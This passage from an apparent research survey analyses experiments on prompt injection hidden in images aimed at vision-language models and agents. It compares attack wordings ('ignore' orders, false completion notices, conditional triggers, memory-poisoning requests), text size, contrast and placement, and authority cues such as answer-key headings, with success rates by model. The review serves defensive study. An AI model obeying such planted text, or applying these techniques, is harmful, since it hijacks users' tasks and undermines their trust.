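When the text was a command, however, larger models seem to have been more likely to obey it, at least among older models. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, showed a range of models a picture of a tiger with a command written on it and asked what was in the picture. Every model could report the written text when asked, but the open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters failed to carry out even the easy command, to give a greeting instead of a description. LLaVA-NeXT with 72 billion parameters, Qwen-VL-Max and OpenAI's GPT-4 models carried it out. Only the GPT-4 models also obeyed a harder command to answer as if the tiger were a different animal.

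This evidence is thin, since each task used only one picture and each model was marked only pass or fail. But it fits the sticky-note results. To resist a misleading label, a model has to weigh the word against what it sees, and to obey a command, it has to be good at following instructions. A better language model may help with both, making the system harder to mislead with labels but more likely to obey commands. Newer models don't all follow this trend. Claude Opus 4.7 is far more capable than any model Zhu tested, yet it carried out none of the image commands in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

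### A command against a description of it

In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels*, the Beihang team replaced each planted command with a neutral description that still contained the marker the attacker wanted in the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B then never appended the marker or used the attacker's format, whether the document was text or an image.

For typed documents, this is a large drop, from 73.17% for the append command and 68.89% for the format command. For images, the comparison is uninformative because the rates with the original commands were already 0.00% and 2.22%. The replace command is a better test, since Qwen carried it out on 77.96% of page images in the main experiment. When the researchers later studied the model's internal workings on 131 of the documents, they again included neutral descriptions for comparison, and none led Qwen to replace its answer. So for one model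 and one kind of attack, the effect of text in an image depended on whether it gave a command or only described one.

However, a neutral description removes the whole request, not just the commanding verb. A page that only mentions a phrase gives the model no reason to answer with that phrase, so almost any theory would predict a rate near zero. The result does rule out that Qwen copies any conspicuous phrase it finds, but it can't show whether an order works better than a polite question or a statement of what somebody wants.

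The same team also kept the request and changed only the string that the model had to output, using either an ordinary phrase or random letters and digits of the same length. Each command appeared alone on a page. When the append command was in an image, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly added the phrase in 25.56% of trials and the random string in 51.11%, so the success rate doubled with no change in the command's grammar. For the format command, the figures were 41.67% and 71.11%. Copying errors can't explain these differences, because a random string should be harder to copy. Perhaps a meaningless code looks like a harmless reference number, while a stray phrase looks out of place in an answer, but the paper doesn't test this. Qwen showed a smaller difference in the same direction for the append command and a small one in the opposite direction for the replace command.

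### Adding to a command, one piece at a time

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of attack wordings in images. The researchers tested an image-editing agent built on GPT-4o. When a user asks for a change to a picture, such as a new hair colour, the agent writes a short program of editing steps. The researchers wrote a competing command in a corner of the picture, calling for an unsafe edit, some other edit, or a task other than editing, such as answering a question. They then put various additions in front of the command: an order to ignore earlier instructions, a false report that the task was complete, a written warning, and a warning icon.

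They counted a success when the agent's program was closer to the attacker's goal than to the user's. Success rates in per cent:

| Addition to the command | Unsafe edit | Other edit | Different task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 7.78 |
| "Ignore" order | 20.67 | 11.33 | 18.67 | 16.89 |
| False "completed" report | 18.00 | 1.33 | 12.00 | 10.44 |
| Warning in words | 26.67 | 8.00 | 21.33 | 18.67 |
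| Warning icon | 24.67 | 2.67 | 4.00 | 10.45 |
| "Ignore" and "completed" | 26.67 | 8.67 | 50.67 | 28.67 |
| All four | 8.00 | 0.67 | 5.33 | 4.67 |

The bare command mostly fails, even though it is already an order. Adding a second order, to ignore earlier instructions, more than doubles the average success rate. A warning does slightly better, although it is meant to attract attention and doesn't tell the model to ignore anything. At least for this agent, more commanding language isn't the only thing that helps, and it may not be the best.

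Each addition also makes the text longer and so easier to notice. The extra length probably explains little of the gain from the "ignore" order, because the false report also adds text but raises the average by less than 3 points. A stricter test would have included irrelevant text of the same length.

Combining "ignore" and "completed" was the most successful, almost entirely because of the commands that set a different task. If the separate gains from the two additions added up, the rate for those commands would be about 29%, but it was about 51%. The two may reinforce each other because a model that treats the first task as finished is less likely to refuse a new one. For the other edit, the combination did slightly worse than the "ignore" order alone.

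With all four additions, the average fell below that of the bare command. Chang and colleagues suggest that the long introduction made the instruction harder for the model to grasp. That is plausible, but they didn't vary length separately or report how well GPT-4o could transcribe each version. So many alarm signals might also have made the text look like an attack. The drop isn't specific to harmful requests, since the same four additions cut the agent's compliance with legitimate notices from 55.87% to 17.34%.

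Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The percentages are consistent with 150 trials per cell, so the gap between 18.00% and 20.67% would be only four trials. The paper's text gives 80.0% as the average success of the warning, but in the table that figure is for copyright warnings, one kind of legitimate notice. The average for misleading commands is the 18.67% given above.

The ranking may not carry over to other models. Against an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, every version had a success rate below 6%, which is too low to compare the wordings.

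### Mentioning the user's question

An attack can also refer to the user's task. The Beihang team wrote three versions of their replace command. One was generic, one repeated the user's question, and one also quoted the start of the passages that answered it. They kept the replacement phrase the same and tested Qwen on 90 documents, with questions that needed either one or two pieces of evidence.

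Repeating the question raised the success rate by 17.78 to 30.00 percentage points over the generic version, in both text and images and for both kinds of question. This is among the clearest known effects of wording in an image, and the commanding verb can't explain it because all the versions share that verb. Repeating the question might work because it makes the command look relevant to the task, or because it makes the command look as if the user wrote it. Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer who wrote a typed passage from its style would fit the second explanation.

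The longest version, which added the quotations, worked as well in text as the version with the question alone, but in images it was the least effective of all, below even the generic wording. This result and the failure of the four combined additions on GPT-4o hint that long commands work less well in images, though neither experiment isolated length. An attacker who plants a document in advance usually doesn't know what the user will ask, so these rates apply only when the attacker knows the question or guesses it correctly.

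Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, report a similar-looking gain from naming objects in the picture. They tested the older GPT-4-turbo on photographs containing commands hidden in a colour close to the background. A standard command succeeded in 41% of trials. When they added a sentence before the command that named the objects in the photograph and told the model to ignore them, success rose to 64%, with the text's colour and position unchanged.

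Nagaraja and colleagues take this as evidence that mentioning the objects makes the model more likely to obey. But the added sentence also contained a complete command of its own, which succeeded in 35% of trials when it appeared alone. Two independent attempts with success rates of 35% and 41% would together succeed in

1 − (1 − 0.35) × (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.62

or 62% of trials. The two commands aren't really independent, as they sit in the same picture, but the calculation shows that giving the order twice could account for nearly all of the gain. To test the effect of the names, the researchers would have needed a version with an equally long second command that didn't mention the objects.

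### Saying it more than once

Repeating a command had mixed effects on Qwen in the Beihang experiments. A second copy of the format command on the page raised the command's success rate in images by 24.44 points. Four copies spread over the document did about as well as four placed together. Repeating the append command changed little. If Qwen can already read that command but nearly always refuses to follow it, more copies can't help much.

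In Zhu's main experiment, repetition probably helped the model read the text. Zhu added a faint command to 500 photographs of cats and dogs, telling the model to name a particular wrong breed, then asked LLaVA-NeXT 72B to choose the breed from four options. At the faintest setting, one copy of the command succeeded in 26.6% of trials, four copies in 35.2% and eight in 37.6%. At the most visible setting, the figures were 69.4%, 76.6% and 76.4%. Extra copies helped least where the text was easiest to see, and going from four to eight did not help there. Zhu suggests that repetition makes the words more likely to be noticed, but that too many copies interfere with one another.

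### Older tests of whole wordings

Before their experiments with hidden text, Nagaraja and colleagues compared twelve differently worded commands, all in bright purple letters in the middle of the photograph. Success on GPT-4-turbo ranged from 73% to 100%, and two wordings reached 100%, including one that repeated the order several times. The wordings also differed in length, and the program shrank any text that didn't fit, so some of the 27-point spread may come from letter size.

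The rates were high in large part because the model received a photograph and no request from a user, so the command had no competing instruction. Zhang and colleagues' pairs of conflicting instructions show how much a competing instruction matters.

*Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) did include a competing request. The user typed a question about a picture, while a strip above the picture told the model to ignore that question and do another task. With one fixed "ignore" wording and 500 pictures, GPT-4V dropped the user's question and did the attacker's task correctly in 15.8% of cases. Google's Gemini did so in 6.6%, and three open models in less than 2%. The twelve wordings were tested on different models and tasks, so the difference in success rates doesn't measure the effect of the competing request. But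 these low rates are a reason not to assume that a wording with a 100% success rate would work as well on an agent that is serving a user.

Models in 2024 also had more trouble reading text in images. Across the five models they tested, Kimura and colleagues found a correlation of 0.861 between attack success and accuracy on questions that required reading text. With only five models, that is suggestive at most, but a weak result for an "ignore" order in 2024 may mean only that the model couldn't read a sentence of that length.

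Another early idea was to make the text look like the beginning of an answer. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*, placed false answers in driving scenes, with or without a short tag announcing that an answer follows. They call the tag a command, although it contains no instruction. When four models had to count objects in pictures containing one false answer, adding the tag hardly changed the share of answers that remained correct. It fell by half a point in two models and rose by 1.5 and 2 points in the others.

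With false answers to several questions at once, the results were mixed. In the counting task, the tagged versions were less effective, and correct answers rose from 1–4% to 7–14%. When the models had to recognize a particular object, the tagged versions were more effective in all four. However, Chung and colleagues added connecting words between the false answers along with the tag, so neither result can be attributed to the tag alone. The tag had almost no effect in the single-answer test, which is the cleanest comparison.

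The language of the text may matter little if the model is multilingual. *CHAI* shows a driving model giving the attacker's answer when the sign was in Chinese, Spanish, or a mixture of Spanish and English. These are individual examples, without success rates to compare across languages.

### Grammatical mood

None of these experiments changes only the grammatical mood, meaning whether a sentence is an order, a question or a statement. No published study seems to have done this for text in images while keeping the request, its length and its appearance the same, so it is still unclear whether commanding verbs themselves make a VLM obey text in a picture. The closest evidence comes from typed text.

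*The language of prompting* (2023) tested grammatical mood directly, but in prompts that users might write. Language models generally did better on tasks such as judging film reviews when the prompt was a question or a command than when it was a statement. Neither questions nor commands were better than the other overall, and in one case a plain statement gave the best result. If models respond to commands because instruction tuning taught them to, the advantage over statements should be much larger after tuning. In most cases it wasn't, although these models are several years old.

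For attacks, how plainly the text asks for an action seems to make a large difference. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) covers attempts to plant false information in an agent's long-term memory. The researchers combined five kinds of wording with four ways of structuring the surrounding text and averaged over the structures. Success rates in per cent:

| Wording | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
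|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request to save | 95.8 | 97.5 | 24.2 |
| Urgent command | 94.2 | 97.5 | 14.2 |
| Request to remember | 56.7 | 72.5 | 23.3 |
| Brief note | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Indirect phrasing | 3.3 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

Explicit requests clearly worked better than indirect ones here. But asking the agent to remember something is also a direct request, and on Kimi and GPT-5.4 it did much worse than asking it to save. The request to save matches the tool the agent has to use, which may matter as much as the grammar. Urgency isn't necessary either, since the plain request to save did at least as well as the urgent wording in all three models.

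In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), an injection succeeded in 25% of trials when it was worded neutrally and 60% when it claimed authority. With only 20 trials for each wording, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Friendly, helpful-sounding text worked about as well as claiming authority, or better.

An immediate command can work less well than a conditional instruction, which takes effect only if something happens later in the conversation. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested 896 malicious goals in both forms, and the conditional form succeeded at least as often in every model. Grok-4.20 carried out none of the immediate commands but 34.2% of the conditional ones. The gap was widest in the models that best resisted immediate commands, so an experiment that compares only commands and statements could make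 those models look safer than they are.

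## Experiments that change size, contrast, position and list layout

Layout is easier to test than wording because researchers can change how a command looks without changing its words. The results are harder to interpret, though, because a cue such as larger type can affect both how well the model reads the command and whether it follows it.

### One page, one change at a time

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) ran a broad set of such tests on three recent commercial models. They took 100 document images, each with an ordinary question from a user, and added one sentence of attack text to the image. An attack succeeded only if the model called the tool the attacker wanted, with every detail exactly right. By default, the sentence ran along the top of the page on a black strip, in type sized to fit it on one line. The researchers then changed the type size, the contrast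 or the position and left the rest alone. Success rates in per cent:

| Rendering | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| 8-pixel type | 7 | 5 | 76 |
| 12-pixel type | 12 | 34 | 71 |
| 16-pixel type | 24 | 43 | 82 |
| 24-pixel type | 32 | 39 | 70 |
| Strip about halfway to the page colour | 26 | 30 | 82 |
| Strip closer to the page colour | 0 | 13 | 82 |
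| Strip almost the page colour | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| Centre of the page | 18 | 0 | 63 |
| Left side | 1 | 14 | 36 |
| Right side | 7 | 6 | 45 |

Tiny type removes most of the attack's success against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and very low contrast removes all of it. GPT-5.5's success rate levels off at about 16 pixels, while Claude's is still higher at the default size than at 24 pixels. Neither change has much effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its rates at fixed sizes range from 65% to 88% with no clear trend, and the highest came from 14-pixel type.

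Gemini's results show that the small and faint words could still be read from the image, so the other two models must have either read them less well or read them and disregarded them. Chen and colleagues didn't ask the models to transcribe the text, so the table doesn't show which. Another of their tests suggests that GPT-5.5, at least, read the words less well. They halved each image's resolution and enlarged it again, which blurs the letters but leaves the strip as large and dark as before. GPT-5.5's rate dropped from 47% to 4%, Claude's to 25% and Gemini's to 57%.

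The strict scoring probably makes type size look more important for obedience than it is, because it counts copying errors as failures. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* corrected the recognition errors in typed transcripts of planted commands. Exact success rose by 14.44 percentage points, but the share of commands that Qwen3-VL-8B tried to carry out rose by only 3.33 points, too little to distinguish from no change. This suggests that misreading mostly caused copying errors and had little effect on whether the model obeyed.

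It is also unclear whether Chen and colleagues chose new attack text for each rendering. If they reused text that had already worked in the default rendering, the comparison favored the default. This could explain some of the smaller differences, but hardly a fall from 47% to 5%. When the researchers moved attack text to a different document with a different question, GPT-5.5 still obeyed it in 30% of trials.

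### How large is large enough?

Nagaraja and colleagues shrank the type in their photographs while keeping its colour and position. They used eight wordings that had each succeeded at least 90% of the time in larger letters. At a tenth of the full type size, none of 800 attempts worked on GPT-4-turbo. The success rate was 10% at a fifth of full size and 37.88% at three tenths. The researchers describe three tenths as a threshold, but it was the largest size in that test, and the success rate was still climbing steeply. The figures look more like a continuing rise that starts somewhere above a tenth of full size.

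Contrast had a similar effect in the same study. When the letters had the average colour of the area behind them, one wording succeeded in 18% of trials. Brightening the letters by 15 steps on the usual 256-step scale raised this to 52%, and by 20 steps to 64%. Because there was no competing request from a user, these figures mainly measure whether GPT-4-turbo could find and read the text.

Larger type doesn't always help if the text has to stay faint. Zhu allowed each pixel to change by only a small amount and tried five type sizes. With eight copies of the command at the faintest setting, the attack succeeded 7.4% of the time at size 10, 37.6% at size 30 and 23.6% at size 50. Zhu attributes the drop at size 50 to large letters extending over less uniform parts of the photograph, where a slight colour change is harder to see. If that is right, legibility explains this result too.

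*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels*, a study from Beihang, varied type size and image resolution together. It exported the same pages at widths of 704, 876 and 1,280 pixels, with type sizes of 20, 26 and 32, and measured how often Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed a planted command to replace its answer. The success rate rose by more than 25 points between the smallest and largest type at the middle width, and also between the narrowest and widest pages at the middle type size.

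Raising the resolution and enlarging the type partly substituted for each other. Resolution mattered more when the type was small, and larger type added less once the resolution was high. This would be expected if both worked by making the letters readable. If large type worked by looking important, it should help on a sharp page too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a success rate that is already high has less room to rise, which would produce a similar pattern. But lower resolution also hurt the model's ordinary reading. On pages without any command, its question-answering score was 42.21 at the coarsest setting and 48.72 at the default. Lowering the resolution to weaken attacks will therefore also make the model's answers worse.

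People are poor judges of what a model can read. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images in which thin, sharp outlines spell one phrase and soft shading behind them spells another. When the images were 512 pixels wide, human readers got the shaded phrase right 96.3% of the time. None of six recent models got it right more than 1% of the time, even when told where to look, although they usually read the outlined phrase correctly. When the researchers shrank the images to 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the models read the shaded phrase correctly 94% to 100% of the time.

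So changing the resolution can affect which words reach the model, as well as how many. The study tested only transcription and contained no commands, but it suggests that text can look "clearly visible" to a person viewing a screenshot without that same text having reached the model.

### Measuring how close a picture is to its own text

*Reading Between the Pixels* proposes a way to estimate how well a rendering will work without trying it on the target model. It uses an embedding model, which turns texts and images into vectors in such a way that a picture and a matching text end up close together. The researchers compute one vector for the typed words and another for the picture of those words. They scale both to length 1 and measure the distance between them:

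d = ‖ v_image / ‖v_image‖ − v_text / ‖v_text‖ ‖

A distance of 0 means that the two vectors point the same way, and a distance of about 1.41 means that they are at right angles. With the embedding model JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 for 6-pixel type to 1.090 for 28-pixel type. This corresponds to a rise in cosine similarity from 0.20 to 0.41, since d² = 2 − 2 cos θ, where d is the distance and θ is the angle between the vectors.

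The researchers rendered 1,000 harmful requests at twelve type sizes and recorded how often four VLMs complied. Compliance was higher at sizes where the average embedding distance was smaller, with a correlation of −0.71 to −0.80 depending on the VLM. With a second embedding model, the correlation was −0.81 to −0.93.

Most of this correlation comes from the smallest sizes. Mistral-Large-3, for example, complied with 15.0% of requests at 6 pixels, 73.5% at 10 pixels and 74.5% at 28 pixels. Its compliance barely changed after 10 pixels, but the distance kept shrinking. If we leave out the 6- and 8-pixel sizes and recalculate from the published JinaCLIP averages, the correlation is about −0.6 for Qwen3-VL-4B, −0.1 for Mistral, +0.2 for GPT-4o and +0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At readable sizes, then, the distance predicts little for Mistral and GPT-4o, and for Claude the relationship is reversed.

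The distance measure also can't rank different texts by how often they succeed. The kind of request with the smallest average distance (1.07) never succeeded as an image on GPT-4o, while another kind with a distance of 1.12 succeeded in 38.4% of cases. The measure is probably best treated as a rough guide to legibility.

Legibility doesn't explain the difference between typed and rendered requests in this study either. The table compares the success rate for typed requests with the best rate for images at any size, in per cent:

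| Model | Typed | Best image size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9 | 48.2 |

Increasing the type size above 10 or 12 pixels made no consistent difference to the large gaps for GPT-4o and Claude, which suggests that poor reading did not cause them. However, the rates measure how often the models answered forbidden questions, not how often they dropped a user's task.

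The researchers also distorted the pictures while keeping the type at 20 pixels. Heavy blur cut Claude's rate from 18.0% to 0.7% and Mistral's from 74.5% to 26.7%. Tilting the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the rates for Claude and Mistral and left GPT-4o's unchanged. Halving the contrast changed the rates by at most about three points.

That last result differs from the one in *Repeat-After-Me*, where fading the strip about halfway to the page colour cut the success rate on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 by more than a third. The difference may lie in what the user asked for. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, the typed message told the model to follow the image, which directed it to the words. In *Repeat-After-Me*, the user had asked about something else. Moderately faint text may fail mainly because the model overlooks or discounts it while doing another task, not because it can't make out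 the letters. The two studies used different models and kinds of attack, so this is only a guess.

### Position, and a page of its own

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, all three models obeyed most often when the text was at the top of the page. Moving it to the centre reduced GPT-5.5's rate from 47% to 0%. Poor legibility seems unlikely to explain the drop, because the text should have had the same dark strip behind it in both positions. The models may treat text at the top like a heading that applies to everything below, or text in the middle may look more like part of the document. The results for the side positions are harder to interpret, because text squeezed into a margin may also have been smaller.

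In photographs, Nagaraja and colleagues had more success with text at the top right and bottom middle, so the top isn't necessarily the best place in every kind of image. They don't give success rates by position.

In most tests in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels*, the Beihang team placed commands inside the document's own text, but in some it put the command on a separate page before or after the document. On the same 90 documents, when the target was an ordinary phrase, using a separate page raised success against Qwen3-VL-8B in images from 0.00% to 51.11% for the append command and from 2.22% to 73.89% for the format command. Typed versions had high success rates in both arrangements.

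Wording may explain part of this large jump, because the separate-page commands also began by referring to the user's question, which had made the replace command more effective in the tests of wording. Placement seems to contribute too. Success in images increased when the researchers kept one long wording fixed and moved the command farther from the evidence it quoted. They didn't test placement alone on the append or format command, where the jump was largest, so nobody knows how much of that jump came from the separate page.

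Poor reading can't fully explain Qwen's earlier resistance, because it could copy out about two thirds of the append commands embedded in the document but carried out none of them. One possibility is that a command surrounded by a document looks like part of the document. Another is that the vision encoder mixes information from the command with information from the surrounding text, which can't happen when the page is otherwise empty.

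Other models didn't show the same jump. GPT-5-nano carried out fewer than 3% of image commands even when the commands were on a separate page. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed append commands more often on a separate page than inside the document for some output strings, and less often for others.

Position can seem to matter more than it does when document quality isn't controlled. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) studied which sources a GPT-5.4 search agent cites from text search results. The agent cited documents in first place 42.3 points more often than documents in fifth place, but search engines also put better documents first. When the researchers swapped two documents that supported the same fact, the higher place raised the citation rate by only 7.9 points, and in a separate set of 56 pairs it gave no advantage.

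### Colour as emphasis

Colour can affect how a model interprets words even when they should be easy to read. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (Ide, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used 100 short printed sentences that mixed praise and criticism. The researchers recoloured only the positive or only the negative words, using dark shades on white, and kept the layout the same. Four open models classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative, scored as +1, 0 and −1.

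Qwen2-VL-7B's average score rose by as much as 0.42 when the positive words were green or blue, and fell by as much as 0.48 when the negative words were red. The two LLaVA models' scores hardly changed, differing by only 0.04 and 0.12 between their most positive and most negative colourings. All these figures are extremes among 36 colourings, so a typical colour change had a smaller effect. When longer sentences had praise in one half and criticism in the other, Qwen2-VL-7B scored them according to the second half every time, whatever the colours.

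This is reasonable evidence that styling can do more than make words readable, at least in some older models. But the task was to judge sentences, none of which gave an order. A red warning might make a model more likely to obey, or just more likely to describe the text as negative.

### Does a list invite the model to complete it?

A numbered list might make a model act because it looks like a set of tasks. If the list is unfinished, there is another possible explanation. Language models learn to predict what comes next, and an empty item is usually followed by text that fills it. A model might therefore complete the list by continuing the text, without treating the picture as an order.

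*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) made this idea well known by reporting that six open VLMs answered harmful requests much more often from pictures of text than from typed questions. Its comparisons don't isolate the effect of the numbering, because the image version without a list also changes the wording of the request and the typed message beside it. A fair test would have removed only the numbers. The unfinished list also can't have been enough by itself, because the same picture mostly failed without a typed message.

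Later work on completion has a similar problem. Tan, Hu and Lee (2026), in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, acknowledge that their attack combines completion, role-play and an image, and that text-only versions often work about as well.

Selvam and Ghosh ran the closest thing to a clean test of list layout, though it involved neither attacks nor images. They took 113 pairs of typed documents from their search agent's records. Both documents in a pair supported the same fact, so the agent could have cited either. They changed one document from continuous paragraphs to a list with one sentence per row, keeping every word in the same order. They then had GPT-5.4 write its answer again with everything else unchanged.

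The list version raised the chance of a citation by 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 12.4. But in the subset of 30 document groups that the researchers ran twice, the list lowered the chance of a citation by 1.7 points the first time and 8.3 points the second. Selvam and Ghosh conclude that list markers have no stable effect of their own. Random variation is a plausible reason for the disagreement, since about 15% of citation decisions changed when GPT-5.4 answered again from identical input.

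A more thorough rewrite, with headings, lists and tables, had a more reliable effect, adding half a citation to the document per answer. It also changed some of the wording, so the gain can't be credited to layout alone. Selvam and Ghosh also cite an experiment in which six models each chose between two made-up sources, and formatting alone made little difference. Even if a list did make a model more likely to cite a source, the model could cite it without following any instructions in it.

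### Isolated effects and inferred ones

Several experiments changed the size, contrast or resolution of the text while keeping the words the same, so the effects of these changes on attack success are well isolated. The usual explanation, that the model reads the words better, is an inference, which is strong for very small or blurred type and weaker for text of moderate contrast. Experiments on document pages isolated the effect of position for three models, but its cause has not been established. Most of the evidence that a separate page helps the attack comes from experiments that also changed other things.

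It is only an inference that numbered or unfinished lists in images affect whether models obey the text. Measuring the effect would take four images of the same request, one for each combination of numbered or unnumbered items and an empty final item or none. All four would need the same line breaks, white space and accompanying typed message. A transcription test would also have to rule out the possibility that some versions are simply easier for the model to read.

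## Experiments that change who the text seems to come from

A logo, an official heading or a teacher's signature suggests where text comes from. The effect of these authority cues is hard to isolate because official-looking text also tends to be large, tidy and well placed. The cleanest experiments therefore keep a claim and its appearance the same and change only the name attached to it.

### One card under four headings

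The best example with images is still GradeTrap, in which Dessai varied the heading on a card that contradicted the model's preferred answer. The test has 60 invented questions about practical trade-offs in 11 fields. Each question has two prepared answers, both defensible, so GradeTrap measures whether a model switches answers, not whether it makes a mistake.

Dessai showed each model every question five times on a plain page to find out which answer it usually supported. A question qualified only if at least four of the five replies supported the same answer. This left 53 questions for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 56 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with 45 qualifying for all three.

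Each model then received six versions of each of its qualifying questions, with each version run three times, always in a new conversation. Two versions had a student's answer and no card. The other four had a student's answer that the model agreed with and the contradicting card, under a different heading in each version. The prompt's instruction to ignore such annotations named all four kinds of card.

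The table gives the share of replies that supported the answer the model had not preferred, for the 45 shared questions, in per cent:

| What the page showed | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student agrees with the model, no card | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Student disagrees, no card | 4.4 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 5.2 |
| Card: alternative answer | 4.4 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
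| Card: peer review | 2.2 | 5.2 | 14.1 | 7.2 |
| Card: teacher review | 16.3 | 5.2 | 15.6 | 12.3 |
| Card: official answer key | 31.1 | 8.9 | 34.8 | 24.9 |

Dessai also compared responses to each question with responses to the same question under the "alternative answer" heading. The official key raised the switching rate by 19.5 percentage points (95% interval 13.6 to 25.7). The teacher's review raised it by 6.9 points (3.2 to 11.1), and the peer review by 1.7 (−1.7 to 5.7), which is compatible with no effect. Simply showing a student's conflicting answer also had a small and uncertain effect.

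Across all the questions that qualified for each model, the official key added about 23 points each for Gemini and Claude, but only 6.0 for GPT-5.6 Luna (1.8 to 11.9).

### What else the heading changes

Some of the 19.5 points may come from what the words in the headings mean rather than from the rank of the card's apparent author. An answer key is by definition the list of answers that count as correct, while "alternative" suggests a second choice.

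Comparing peer review with teacher review is a better test of rank, because the two cards differ only in who wrote the review. The gap is about 5 points, and nearly all of it comes from Gemini. Claude switched about equally often for a peer and a teacher, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rate was the same for both. So the evidence that an official key matters is much stronger than the evidence that models defer more to people of higher rank.

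GradeTrap also has no version without the instruction to ignore the cards. The effect clearly persisted despite the instruction, but it may have been larger without it.

The questions also limit the result. Dessai produced them with a language model's help, and no experts in the 11 fields checked them. Because both answers to each question are defensible, switching isn't an error, and models might switch less often if the card were plainly wrong. Dessai saw two other Gemini models give wrong answers to factual questions when the image contained a false authority cue, but didn't measure how often this happened. The main test covers three of the smaller commercial models, in English only.

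About 86% of the replies didn't match either prepared answer word for word, so another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored them. Relying on a model for this is probably a minor weakness, because it only had to decide which of two known answers a short reply supported, and it agreed with a human checker in 98.5% of the sampled cases where the checker was reasonably confident.

### A newspaper's name and its layout

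A heading states where an answer comes from, while page design only hints at it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, separated the two by making screenshots of news articles and varying the page style and the masthead independently of the text. They wrote six articles on uncontroversial subjects, such as a reservoir repair, and used a sober broadsheet style and a tabloid style. Each page had either no masthead, an invented name, a real newspaper's name in plain lettering, or the real newspaper's logo without its name.

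They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the page was a credible, trustworthy news source and measured how strongly it leaned towards "yes" over "no". Their unit is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other:

log-odds = ln( P(yes) / P(no) )

Zero means that the two answers are equally likely, and a negative value means that "no" is more likely. Here are the results for one outlet in each style:

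| Page style and outlet | No masthead | Name as text | Real logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadsheet, BBC | +0.41 | +3.91 | +5.82 |
| Tabloid, *The Sun* | −0.58 | −0.66 | −0.89 |

The broadsheet style alone gives +0.41, or about a 60% chance of "yes". Adding the BBC's logo raises this to +5.82, or about 99.7%. *The Sun*'s logo moves the result only slightly further towards "no". A logo's effect therefore seems to depend on what the model has learned about the outlet, since a famous logo alone doesn't make a page credible.

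Across eight outlets, with the name shown as text, scores ranged from +6.32 for *The New York Times* (95% interval 6.04 to 6.66) to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer* (−4.78 to −4.38). Page style may explain part of this range, because the four respected outlets had the broadsheet style and the other four had the tabloid style. But the *Daily Mail* and the *Enquirer* had the same style, and their scores still differed by about 6.

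Liao and Cao then tested the outlet against the quality of the reporting. They wrote two versions of each article with the same facts and nearly the same length. One cited named people and public records, and the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational phrasing. Average log-odds were:

| Outlet | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| Respected | +4.87 | +1.58 |
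| Less respected | −1.00 | −4.21 |

The outlet determined whether the model leaned towards "yes" or "no", and its effect was 1.79 times that of the sourcing (1.41 to 2.36). The model did detect the difference in sourcing. When Liao and Cao asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answer depended almost entirely on the article rather than the outlet.

They describe this as the model trusting the masthead over the evidence. But they had asked about the news *source*, and a respected newspaper can print a weak article and still be respected, so it is reasonable to answer mostly from the masthead. The size of the effect also depends on how the question is worded. With four other wordings, the range across outlets shrank from 10.9 to between 3.3 and 4.6. Asking whether the article's main claim was true would be a fairer test of misplaced trust.

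Telling the model to weigh only the evidence in the article cut the gap between respected and less respected outlets from 5.79 to 0.65. In GradeTrap, a clear effect remained despite a similar instruction. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but one possible reason is that the articles contained other evidence the model could use, while GradeTrap's questions had no correct answer.

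### Cues that look official and do little

Some cues that make text look official work better than others. Liao and Cao compared five such cues in seven open VLMs. They divided each cue's effect by the effect of good sourcing, so a ratio above 1 means the cue counted for more than the sourcing. The ratio exceeded 1 in five of the seven models for the outlet's name and in four for a well-known web address in a browser bar. It never exceeded 0.55 for a famous journalist's byline or 0.16 for a named expert quoted in the text.

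Page layout (a broadsheet page versus a social media post) had a ratio of 0.21 to 0.78 in five models, and 0.94 and 1.12 in the other two. The highest ratio was for InternVL3-2B, one of the smallest models tested, and its layout effect was not statistically significant. A ratio can be high just because a model hardly responds to sourcing.

In a small side test, the page style contradicted a written label about the source. Qwen followed the style on all 6 broadsheet pages but on only 2 of 12 tabloid or social media pages. That could mean a respectable look is especially persuasive, but a slight general tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same pattern.

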